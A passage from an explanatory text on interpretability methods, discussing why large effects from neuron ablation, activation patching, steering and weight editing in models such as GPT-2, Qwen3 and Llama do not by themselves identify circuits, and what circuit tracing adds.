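An intervention can also succeed through a part of the model that does nothing in the unedited run. The best-studied examples involve directions, which are weighted mixtures of neurons. In subspace patching, a researcher copies from a source run only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h\right) v$$

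Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong using a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero on every input. The third carries $x$ to the output.

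Suppose a researcher now patches from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1, along an equal mixture of the first two units. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. The disconnected unit's value differs between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant unit. Patching the second unit alone would have done nothing, since its value is zero in both runs. A dormant neuron affects the output only when an edit gives it a value that ordinary inputs don't produce.

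Makelov and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in GPT-2, using the Mary and John sentences. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as desired. They wanted to transfer information about which name came first, which should make the model prefer "John" to "Mary". In the table, 100% means the patch removed the whole margin between the names on average, and a negative value means it increased the margin.

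| What the researchers patched | Reduction in margin |
|---|---|
| Trained direction inside the MLP block of layer 8 | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole hidden layer of that MLP block | −8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% |

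All three patches indicate that the residual stream contains the order of the names and that later layers use it. Inside the MLP block, patching a single direction has a large effect, but patching the whole layer has almost none. The researchers could find an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar problem with weight edits that change a stored fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Hase and colleagues had already observed that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that one popular kind of edit, when made in any of a wide range of middle layers in the larger GPT-2 XL, is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. This intervention also stops working without its disconnected part. A successful edit to a layer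 is therefore poor evidence that the fact is stored there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the inventors of distributed alignment search, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the third unit of the toy network fails the same test, even though it plainly determines the output. Its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a part with no effect on the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder alone raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. So a direction isn't necessarily spurious if it loses most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed.

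Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to such a task, so one that removes almost half the margin matters even if it rarely changes the final choice. Wu and colleagues' objection to the facts experiment is stronger, because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts and could simply have learned to produce one particular answer.

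The toy example undermines one of the tests, but the case against the MLP block also rests on the finding that patching the whole block didn't transfer the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues note that the block might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other, which would also explain this finding. They consider this unlikely because it would require nearly exact cancellation in many layers, and because random weights gave the same result. On either reading, the block as a whole doesn't supply this information to the rest of the unedited model, and the trained patch makes it do so.

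*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how a part can have more effect than the whole. It proves that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts and each is patched separately, their effects add up to the effect of patching the whole activation, as long as the model responds roughly linearly. A part can then exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. By this rule, the rest of GPT-2's MLP layer would contribute about −55%, since $46.7 - 54.7 = -8$. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the usual training objective favours such parts because it keeps rewarding larger effects. When they trained directions to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. Comparing a trained patch with a patch of the whole activation is therefore a useful check, although a small effect from the whole doesn't rule out cancellation between its parts.

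### Supports for many behaviours

A component can be both used and necessary for a behaviour and still reveal little about it. Cutting the power to a house stops the heating, but it also stops the lights and the fridge. Similarly, a neuron in a language model might keep the residual stream within the range in which later layers work properly. Zeroing it would stop the behaviour under study along with many others.

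Yavuz found a possible case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing twelve selected neurons reduced the margin by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The answers depend on these neurons, but the neurons apparently carry no information about any particular city. The experiment tested no other kind of task, so it is still unclear whether they are a general support.

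### Causes as parts of sufficient conditions

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), J. L. Mackie considers a short circuit that investigators blame for a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because something else could have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. Mackie called it an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

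The INUS label fits a lever well. On a prompt with neither word, writing 2 into the idle neuron $I$ produces "Prize" only while the guard $G$ keeps $D$ silent, so the edit is one part of a sufficient condition, and other sufficient conditions exist. But the main neuron $A$, which the unedited model uses, is also an INUS condition, so the label does not distinguish it from an artificial lever.

For something to be the cause on a particular occasion, Mackie also required that the other parts of its sufficient condition be present and that rival sufficient conditions be absent. The standard objection is that this rule fails when there is a backup. On "Nobel Peace", the two words and an active guard are enough for the answer when combined with either an intact $A$ or an intact $B$, and both combinations are present. Under Mackie's rule, $A$ therefore did not cause the answer, even though $A$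 produced it without any contribution from $B$.

In discussing the Hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the layers that would compensate for it. They suggest using the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016). One of Halpern's definitions lets us change a suspected cause while holding other variables at their actual values. If we hold $B$ at zero and remove $A$, the answer disappears, so $A$ counts as a cause. The definition of "used" above applies the same method but holds only the silent components fixed.

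### Mutual manipulability

Something can cause a behaviour without being part of the mechanism for it. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. In neuroscience, a researcher might stimulate a brain region to see whether memory performance changes, then give the subject a memory task to see whether the region's activity changes.

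For a language model, the second half means changing the prompt so that the behaviour starts or stops, and recording the neuron's activation. The idle neuron $I$ fails this half because its activation is zero on every prompt. Yavuz's twelve neurons nearly fail it too, at least for changes from one capital to another.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter object in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness* (2016) that any intervention on a behaviour also changes some of the parts that make it up, so it can't isolate an influence of the whole on a part. A new prompt, for example, changes thousands of activations at once, including many that respond only to its wording. The direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network even passes both halves of the test. It varies with the input because of its disconnected unit and changes the output because of its dormant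 one.

### Command neurons

Neuroscientists have argued over the same inferences since the 1960s, when Wiersma and Ikeda found that stimulating certain single nerve cells in crayfish set off rhythmic movements of the swimmerets, the small limbs under the abdomen. They called these cells command neurons. Researchers later applied the term to many cells that could trigger a behaviour when stimulated, whether or not the cells normally triggered it.

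Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss proposed a stricter definition in *The Command Neuron Concept* (1978), by which a command neuron must be both necessary and sufficient for starting a behaviour. They asked experimenters to record the neuron while the animal responds normally to a stimulus, to check that the stimulus no longer produces the response once the neuron is removed, and to check that making the neuron fire in its normal pattern produces the complete response. Requiring the normal pattern excludes behaviour that appears only under unnaturally strong stimulation. They used the term "command system" for a group of neurons that passed these tests when its single cells did not.

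Redundancy makes the removal test hard to pass. The Mauthner cells, a pair of large neurons in fish, were among the best candidates because they fire just before a rapid escape turn. Eaton, Lavender and Wieland reported in 1982 that goldfish could still make fast escapes through other pathways after the researchers destroyed these cells. Under the strict definition, this result counts against the Mauthner cells, although they may still contribute to escapes in intact fish.

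Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara later criticised the phrase in *"Necessary and Sufficient" in Biology Is Not Necessarily Necessary* (2018). In logic, a necessary and sufficient condition is a single condition that holds exactly when the outcome does. In the laboratory, "necessary" usually means that silencing a neuron's natural activity stops the behaviour, while "sufficient" means that artificial activation produces it. The two experiments test different conditions, so together they don't establish a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The Yoshiharas count the discrediting of command neurons among the harms of this confusion. They suggest the terms "indispensable" and "inducing" instead, but prefer a description of what the experiment did and its limits. Neither term describes whether a neuron is active when the animal behaves normally, so the recordings that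 Kupfermann and Weiss asked for are still needed.

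## Why a large effect does not identify a circuit

An edit that changes an answer a lot is not necessarily better evidence about a circuit than one that changes it a little, because the size of an effect depends on more than the neuron's role in the unedited model. It also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation, the strength of the push, the model's original confidence, the number of edits the researcher tried, and where in the network the edit acts.

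### The replacement value

Attribution scores treat the effect of an edit as a slope times the distance the edit moves the activation. The slope is a property of the model, but the distance depends on the replacement value, which the researcher chooses. An edit can have a large effect just because the chosen value is far from the neuron's usual activation.

In Yavuz's capital-city experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions with two options each, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", after seeing three worked examples. Yavuz zeroed every neuron in layers 14 and 21 one at a time, then selected twelve neurons, the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by attribution score.

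The selected neurons passed the usual checks. Zeroing them removed 27% of the margin, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers removed almost nothing. Adding up the neurons' separate effects predicted the effect of every possible subset almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). The pattern of effects was nearly the same when Yavuz rephrased the questions, and zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions removed 24% of the margin. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest single effect on all ten original questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options. But other replacement values gave a very different result:

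| New value for the twelve neurons | Margin removed |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Value from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Value from another question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |

These results are compatible because the edits move the activations by very different distances. The median activation size was 2.53, and the median distance from a neuron's average on the other questions was 0.12. Zeroing therefore moves a typical neuron about $2.53 / 0.12 \approx 21$ times further than resampling. If the effect is proportional to the distance, an effect of 27% should shrink to about $27\% / 21 \approx 1.3\%$. It could shrink further if some of the changes raise the margin and others lower it.

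This estimate is only rough, because a value from one other question can be further away than the average, and effects that add up across neurons need not be linear in each neuron. Still, it is close to what Yavuz measured. The answers depend on a nearly constant signal from these neurons that does not identify the correct city.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes the same distinction by splitting a component's output into its average over a reference set and its variation around it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The study therefore treats a large effect from zero ablation as evidence only that the model needs the component "under complete removal".

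Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the current input (deletion) or insert misleading information (spoofing). To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant value that does the least damage on average. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because its average damage is an average of the damage done by different constants. On the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2, for the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as the component's average value, and 17.7% as much as values from random other sentences.

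By this standard, nearly all of the 27% in Yavuz's experiment would count as spoofing, since replacing the activations with a constant average did almost no damage. But this classification depends partly on how Li and Janson define a component's contribution. They count only information about the particular input, which excludes a constant signal even if the model needs it.

Zeroing does not always exaggerate the effect of removing a component. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on school math problems fell by about 41% when five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B were replaced with zeros and 36% when they were replaced with averages. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) suggest a reason for such similar results in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. Most of the attention-block units they examined had activations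 centred on zero, so zero and the average were almost the same value.

Resampling can reduce accuracy more than zeroing or averaging does. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the values of half of these units in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zeros and to 50% with averages. It fell to between 18% and 27% with values from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text. Yavuz took replacement values from questions of the same kind, so they were close to the originals.

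Replacing neurons' values with those from a closely related input can also reduce accuracy more than replacing them with averages, if the copied values push the model towards the wrong answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a case in Qwen2.5-32B. Setting neurons selected for language tasks to their averages reduced accuracy on those tasks by 6.2 points, while copying in their values from an alternative input reduced it by 19.6 points.

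In activation patching, the size of the effect depends on the run that receives the copied activation. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of preparing that run in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). One adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject of a sentence, and the other swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. When they restored activations in GPT-2 XL, the effect at the most important MLP layers was two to five times larger with noise than with a swap.

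Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts other parts of the model. In the smaller GPT-2, certain attention heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. After the researchers added noise, the heads gave 26% to that name and 21% to the other one. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible because swaps produce ordinary inputs, but they do not claim that every result from noise is wrong.

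### The dose

Zeroing a neuron changes its activation only by its current value, while setting it to a new value can change it by any amount. A large change alters the whole residual stream, by an amount that can be calculated with simple geometry.

Let $r$ be the residual stream where the neuron writes to it, and let $v$ be the neuron's output direction. Increasing the activation by $t$ gives

$$r(t) = r + t v$$

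Suppose that $v$ is perpendicular to $r$, which is nearly true of most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The original stream and the push then form the two short sides of a right triangle, so the new stream has length $\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + t^2\|v\|^2}$. If $g = t\|v\| / \|r\|$ is the length of the push relative to the original stream, the cosine of the angle between the new stream and the neuron's direction is

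$$\cos\theta = \frac{t\|v\|}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + t^2\|v\|^2}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

The cosine with the original stream is $1/\sqrt{1+g^2}$. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

| Relative push $g$ | Alignment with the neuron's direction | Alignment with the original stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
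| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Later blocks rescale the stream before reading it, so they respond mainly to its direction. As the push grows, that direction becomes almost the same for every prompt, and the model loses the information it needs to answer any particular one. (The extra length also matters somewhat, because later blocks add their outputs to a longer vector and so turn it less.)

The preprint *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) uses this geometry to explain why some single-neuron edits control a behaviour and others only break the model. It defines two thresholds on $\cos\theta$: the trigger, where the behaviour changes, and the collapse ceiling, where the output turns into repetition or nonsense. A neuron can control the behaviour coherently only if the trigger is below the ceiling.

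The clearest example is a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Liu pushed the stream along this neuron's direction while the model completed sums such as "3+4=". The model added as usual until the alignment reached about 0.3, then switched to multiplication and produced "3 × 4 = 12". The output began to break down at an alignment of about 0.75, and the ceiling was near 0.84. Solving the formula for $g$ gives a push of about 0.31 times the length of the stream for the switch, 1.1 times for the first breakdown and 1.5 times for the ceiling. Someone who tested this neuron only at a relative push of 0.1 would see no effect, and someone who tested it only at 3 would see just broken output.

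The second example is a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B. A suitable push made the model answer in Chinese on all 12 English prompts, and the switch could happen even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. Near the ceiling, the output was still in Chinese but no longer made sense. A test that checked only the language would count these answers as successes. In both examples, reversing the sign of the push did not produce the switch.

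Almost any neuron has a large effect if the push is strong enough. Liu pushed along the directions of randomly chosen neurons and found that the output collapsed at an average relative push between 1.37 and 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models. In a Gemma 3 model, 0.31 was enough. So if an edit ruins a behaviour at these strengths, we learn little about the neuron unless random neurons leave the behaviour intact at the same relative push.

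Liu acknowledges that the rule about the two thresholds is close to a definition, since coherent control means changing the behaviour before the output collapses. The theory is useful only if it can predict the thresholds. Liu estimates the ceiling from the model's weights and one ordinary run, with a correction for each model family, but has to measure the trigger or use the value from similar behaviours.

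The two examples also do not show that the unedited models use these neurons to choose a language or an operation. In most of Liu's measurements, the unedited stream was almost perpendicular to the neuron's direction, so the neuron normally contributes far less than the edit does. Kupfermann and Weiss's test for command neurons would exclude this kind of evidence because it requires a normal firing pattern.

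### The original margin

An edit changes the answer only if it removes more than the margin. The same edit can therefore seem powerful on one prompt and useless on another, even if it reduces the margin by the same amount on both. The table shows an edit that always reduces the margin by 2, with probabilities calculated over only the two competing answers.

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability of the correct answer | Does the answer change? |
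|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 99.97% → 99.75% | No |
| 3 | 1 | 95% → 73% | No |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 62% → 18% | Yes |

A researcher who counted only changed answers would find an effect in the third row and nothing in the other two. Reporting the loss as a share of the margin doesn't solve the problem, because the same loss of 2 is 25% of the first margin and 400% of the third. In Yavuz's second experiment, on two-step questions, separate small groups of neurons could each change the answer more often when the original margin was small. It therefore helps to report the original margin along with the change.

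A low starting probability can also hide an effect. Zhang and Nanda looked for attention heads in GPT-2 that lower the score of the correct name. In the run they patched, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower the average by more than 0.03. When they measured probabilities, they missed a head that earlier work had identified as harmful, but they detected it with the logit margin.

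Long answers have no single margin, but some failures are still easier to prevent than others. Two of the loops that Lazaridis and colleagues recorded in Gemma's 31B model disappeared when the researchers regenerated the answers with different software and no edit. The new software may have made different random choices. Because the loops could disappear without an edit, their absence after one would not have shown much about the edit.

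### The number of edits tried

The measured effect of an edit is partly luck, and a search for the best result favours edits that were lucky. For instance, suppose a model loops on half of its answers to a prompt, and a researcher tests useless edits that only reshuffle the model's random choices. If the eight test answers are independent, an edit has a $(1/2)^8 = 1/256$ chance of producing no loops. Yet if the researcher tries 200 such edits, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

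$$1 - \left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{200} \approx 54\%$$

On eight new answers, the winning edit would still leave four loops on average. In practice, edits to the same model tend to succeed and fail together, so the exact figure would differ. But the number of attempts grows quickly. A search over 50 neurons, four operations and five strengths already includes 1,000 edits.

An effect shrinks more on new inputs when the original measurement was noisier. In Yavuz's experiment, zeroing the neurons removed 27% of the margin on the original questions and 24% on new ones, and some of that difference may come from the questions themselves. The neurons had similar effects on every question, so luck had little influence on which neurons were selected. The results for Gemma's E2B were much noisier, and the one-neuron edit's perfect score did not carry over to the held-out set.

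Matched random controls don't fix this problem if the researcher compares them with the selected edit on the same inputs used for the search, because the selected edit is the best of many attempts and each random control is only one. For a fair comparison, the researcher needs to either run an equally long search over random edits or test all the edits on fresh inputs, as Lazaridis and colleagues did.

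Fresh inputs correct an exaggerated effect but don't reveal what the neuron does. Yavuz's neurons passed this test too.

### The place of the edit

Even a large effect that persists on new inputs does not show that the edit acted where the model normally produces the behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether effective edits act there, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. To estimate where the model carried each fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence, restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer.

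Hase and colleagues found that edits were not more successful where the restoration effect was larger, as they should be if editing works best where the model carries a fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the restoration effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the restoration effect raised this to only 94.8%.

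ROME's results alone may be a weak test of whether the restoration effect predicts editing success, because they leave little variation to explain. ROME achieved at least 96% of the maximum possible change on average at every layer tested except the last. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the restoration effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation, and that maximum came from a task they designed to resemble the restoration test.

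Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some of them do. An edit to one layer may then override information from other layers. They conclude that finding where a model carries a fact and finding where best to change it are different questions, but they do not conclude that their localisation results are wrong. Their experiments cover short factual statements and whole layers in models of up to six billion parameters.

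Wang and Veitch (2025) extended the result to smaller components and a different behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, they studied edits that make Alpaca-7B answer questions more truthfully. They began with an existing method that picks the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best predict whether an answer is true, then adds a fixed vector to each. This worked much better on the selected heads than on random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were special.

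Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, instead of using a fixed method. The selected heads lost their advantage: edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well, and both sets came close to the result of training all the heads. They also trained edits to 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these worked as well as training all the heads, and none of those five heads was good at predicting whether an answer was true. The original random control had therefore shown only that one kind of edit suited the selected heads.

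Random heads passed the test in 5 of 24 cases, or about 21%. Even if a head that handles truthfulness always passed, it would be only $24/5 = 4.8$ times as likely to pass as a random head. If a researcher initially gave a head a 1% chance of having this role, a successful edit would raise that to roughly 5%.

The figure for single MLP neurons could be quite different. Wang and Veitch could choose any output direction available to a head, and they let the strength of the edit depend on the outputs of all the heads in that layer. Editing one MLP neuron can only change how strongly it writes in a fixed direction, so fewer neurons may be able to produce a given behaviour by chance. The random controls in the Gemma study are an early attempt to estimate this rate, but five per model are too few to measure it precisely.

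Lazaridis and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues as a precedent for the mismatch between layers in E2B, and suggest that the later layers commit the model to a particular word, while an earlier edit changes whether the answer enters a loop.

### What a large effect does establish

A large effect that persists on fresh inputs shows that setting the neuron to that value changes the output under those conditions, so the neuron is connected to the behaviour. Yavuz calls such a result an "existence proof" for a sufficient intervention. It can be useful in practice, because someone who only wants to stop a failure may not need to know how it arises.

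Large effects support stronger or weaker conclusions depending on the edit. If pushing the neuron to an extreme value changes the behaviour, later layers can respond to the neuron's direction, but the model may never use it this way. If setting the neuron to zero stops the behaviour, the behaviour depends on something the neuron normally supplies, although this may be a constant signal. If copying in the neuron's activation from a similar input changes the behaviour, ordinary differences in that activation affect the output. A modest effect from copying can therefore be better evidence that a neuron carries relevant information than a much larger effect from zeroing.

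Yavuz's experiment shows only that Qwen3-0.6B's answers about capital cities depend on the nearly constant output of neuron 692. It does not show which earlier components keep that output steady, or which later ones turn it into a preference for the correct answer.

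## What tracing a circuit adds to a successful edit

Tracing a circuit means working out which earlier components set a neuron's activation, which later components respond to it, and what the neuron contributes in between. This is the best way to show that a neuron is part of how the model normally produces an answer, and not just a lever for changing it. If the trace correctly predicts when the neuron is active, what changes downstream when its value changes, and how the answer changes as a result, it is hard to argue that the edit just happened to hit a neuron that can alter the answer.

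Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", in which an attention head passes the word "Nobel" on to a neuron, shows what such predictions look like. Zeroing the neuron shows only that the completion needs it. The traced circuit also predicts that:

- the neuron is active on "Nobel Peace" but not on "Nobel laureate" or "world peace";
- blocking the head silences the neuron, and silencing the neuron lowers the logit of "Prize";
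- copying the neuron's activation from "Nobel Peace" into a run on "world peace" makes "Prize" more probable;
- the model still completes "Nobel Peace" when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit.

A neuron can matter under zero ablation and still fail the copying test, as Yavuz's capital-city neurons did.

### Interchange interventions

Copying a value between inputs becomes a much stricter test when the researcher first writes down the algorithm that the model might be using. The algorithm is a small causal model with named intermediate variables, and the researcher assigns each variable to a set of neurons. In an interchange intervention, the network runs on a base input $b$ while those neurons take the values they had on a source input $s$. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the two answers agree:

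$$M(b;\, N \leftarrow N(s)) = A(b;\, Z \leftarrow Z(s))$$

$M$ is the network, $N$ the set of neurons, $A$ the algorithm and $Z$ the variable. If the network and the algorithm give the same answer for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing the neurons has the same effect as changing the variable they stand for. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the answers agree. Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed this approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

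When researchers copy neuron activations from one prompt into another, the choice of source prompt affects what the result can show. Suppose a model correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the proposed algorithm first finds the state and then its capital. A researcher could copy the activations of the supposed "state" neurons from a question about the capital of the state containing Oakland. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the neurons might represent California, but they might also carry the finished answer. A better source would be a question about the nickname of the state containing Oakland. If the neurons represent the state, the model should still answer "Sacramento", which is unlikely to happen by accident because it is the correct answer to neither question.

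The same reasoning can rule out a plausible explanation. Yavuz asked small models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" and replaced the activations of twelve neurons with those from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models begin their answers with the intermediate name ("Simba" instead of "Scar") on 9 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Copying twelve random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

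These neurons must carry something that differs between the two questions, such as which name the model is about to give. The intermediate step is Simba in both questions, so copying a representation of Simba alone should have left the answer at "Scar". Some of the effect is also disruption, because copying activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. Yavuz therefore does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate name.

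When a model's outputs match an algorithm's predictions under interchange interventions, this is evidence for the algorithm only for the inputs and variables tested. The evidence is weaker if the researcher trained the edited direction to produce the match, because that direction may act through a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

To test whether a small set of neurons could account for a behaviour, Arora and colleagues ablated the rest. Their first task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 450,000 neurons. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The sentences followed four templates. For each, the researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

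RelP, the method used to rank the neurons, improves on the ordinary attribution score by treating parts of the model as fixed. For example, Llama's neurons use the function $\phi(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is a gate between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the slope gives 2.18, which overstates the output. RelP fixes the gate at 0.88 and multiplies the input by that instead, which gives exactly 1.76.

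RelP does the same with the rescaling of the residual stream and with the attention pattern, which determines how much information each position takes from every other. Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient, because otherwise it would credit the full product to each of them. The scores in each layer then add up to the same total. RelP needs one backward pass, while the averaged-slopes method the researchers compared it with needs ten. However, RelP cannot measure a neuron's influence on the attention patterns of later heads, so the researchers ran the final tests on the original model.

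Two measures describe how well a circuit does. Let $m_M$ be the intact model's average margin, $m_\varnothing$ the margin with every candidate unit ablated, $m_C$ the margin with only the circuit left intact, and $m_{M \setminus C}$ the margin with only the circuit ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{M \setminus C} - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing}$$

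A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the four margins were, in order, 5, 1, 4.8 and 1.2, faithfulness would be $3.8/4 = 0.95$ and completeness would be $0.2/4 = 0.05$.

Completeness detects backups that faithfulness misses. Suppose a circuit contains a main neuron but not the backup that would replace it. The circuit still works when the researcher ablates everything else, so it is perfectly faithful. But when the researcher ablates the circuit itself, the backup takes over and completeness is 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a component.

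Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures, averaged over the four templates. They found that neuron circuits could be as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations in a larger set of units. Earlier work had often dismissed neurons as units of analysis and used sparse autoencoders instead. Part of the neurons' earlier disadvantage came from measuring the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons in its hidden layer. Circuits built from those output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger.

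This result is much better evidence than a large effect from one edit, because it shows that the selected neurons can support subject-verb agreement and that the other neurons cannot easily do so without them. But the 200 neurons do not work alone. The researchers ablated the other neurons by setting each to its average activation, so those neurons could still supply any constant signal that agreement requires. The attention blocks also kept working, and agreement depends on them to bring information about the subject to the verb's position.

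A circuit in the strict sense includes the connections between neurons, so Arora and colleagues also scored the connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. They estimated how strongly each neuron directly drives each later one and weighted the result by the later neuron's importance to the output. About 100,000 connections were enough for a faithfulness of over 80%. That is too many to follow by eye, unlike a list of 200 neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that comprehensive circuits are still too large to interpret easily.

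Such sparse circuits may develop gradually during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the neurons through which the subject of a sentence affects the model's output. In one training run, the set of neurons used to measure how concentrated these effects are shrank from 766 to 12, and each later set was drawn largely from the one before.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

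The second task in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* comes closer to tracing an algorithm. Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of the same Llama model 50 questions like the one about Dallas and traced a circuit for each. For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most probable next tokens, except for 12 they excluded by hand. This left 257.

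They interpreted these neurons using descriptions written by a language model. For each neuron, they used the description from which another model could best predict the neuron's activations. The researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, labeled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported for a different model, using features from a separately trained network rather than neurons. The match is encouraging, but choosing 23 of 257 neurons by meaning makes it easy to find the categories one expects.

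The researchers therefore tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. This fits the proposed algorithm well, because the second step still seems to run, but with a different state as its input. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the top answer in line with that group's label.

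These tests are weaker than interchange interventions. If the label "Texas" is right, suppressing the group should lead to the wrong state, but the label doesn't determine which one. Copying in the group's values from a question about Oakland should produce "Sacramento", a specific prediction that could clearly fail. The researchers also chose a multiplier for each group, which makes the tests somewhat easier to pass.

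Neuron 8079 in layer 23, described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. The researchers scaled its activation to values between zero and twice its normal level on all 50 questions. In most cases, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

This is far better evidence that a neuron plays a role in the computation than the repetition edit in Gemma's E2B provides. The neuron is active when the model answers normally, and a moderate change to its activation is enough to cause the mistake we would expect if the model completed the first step but not the second. It is still unclear whether the neuron helps retrieve the capital of a particular state or gives a general boost to the names of capitals that other components have retrieved. Swapping its value between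 questions about two states would help decide. If the neuron only gives a general boost, its value from a California question should work just as well for Texas.

### The case that neurons are already clean

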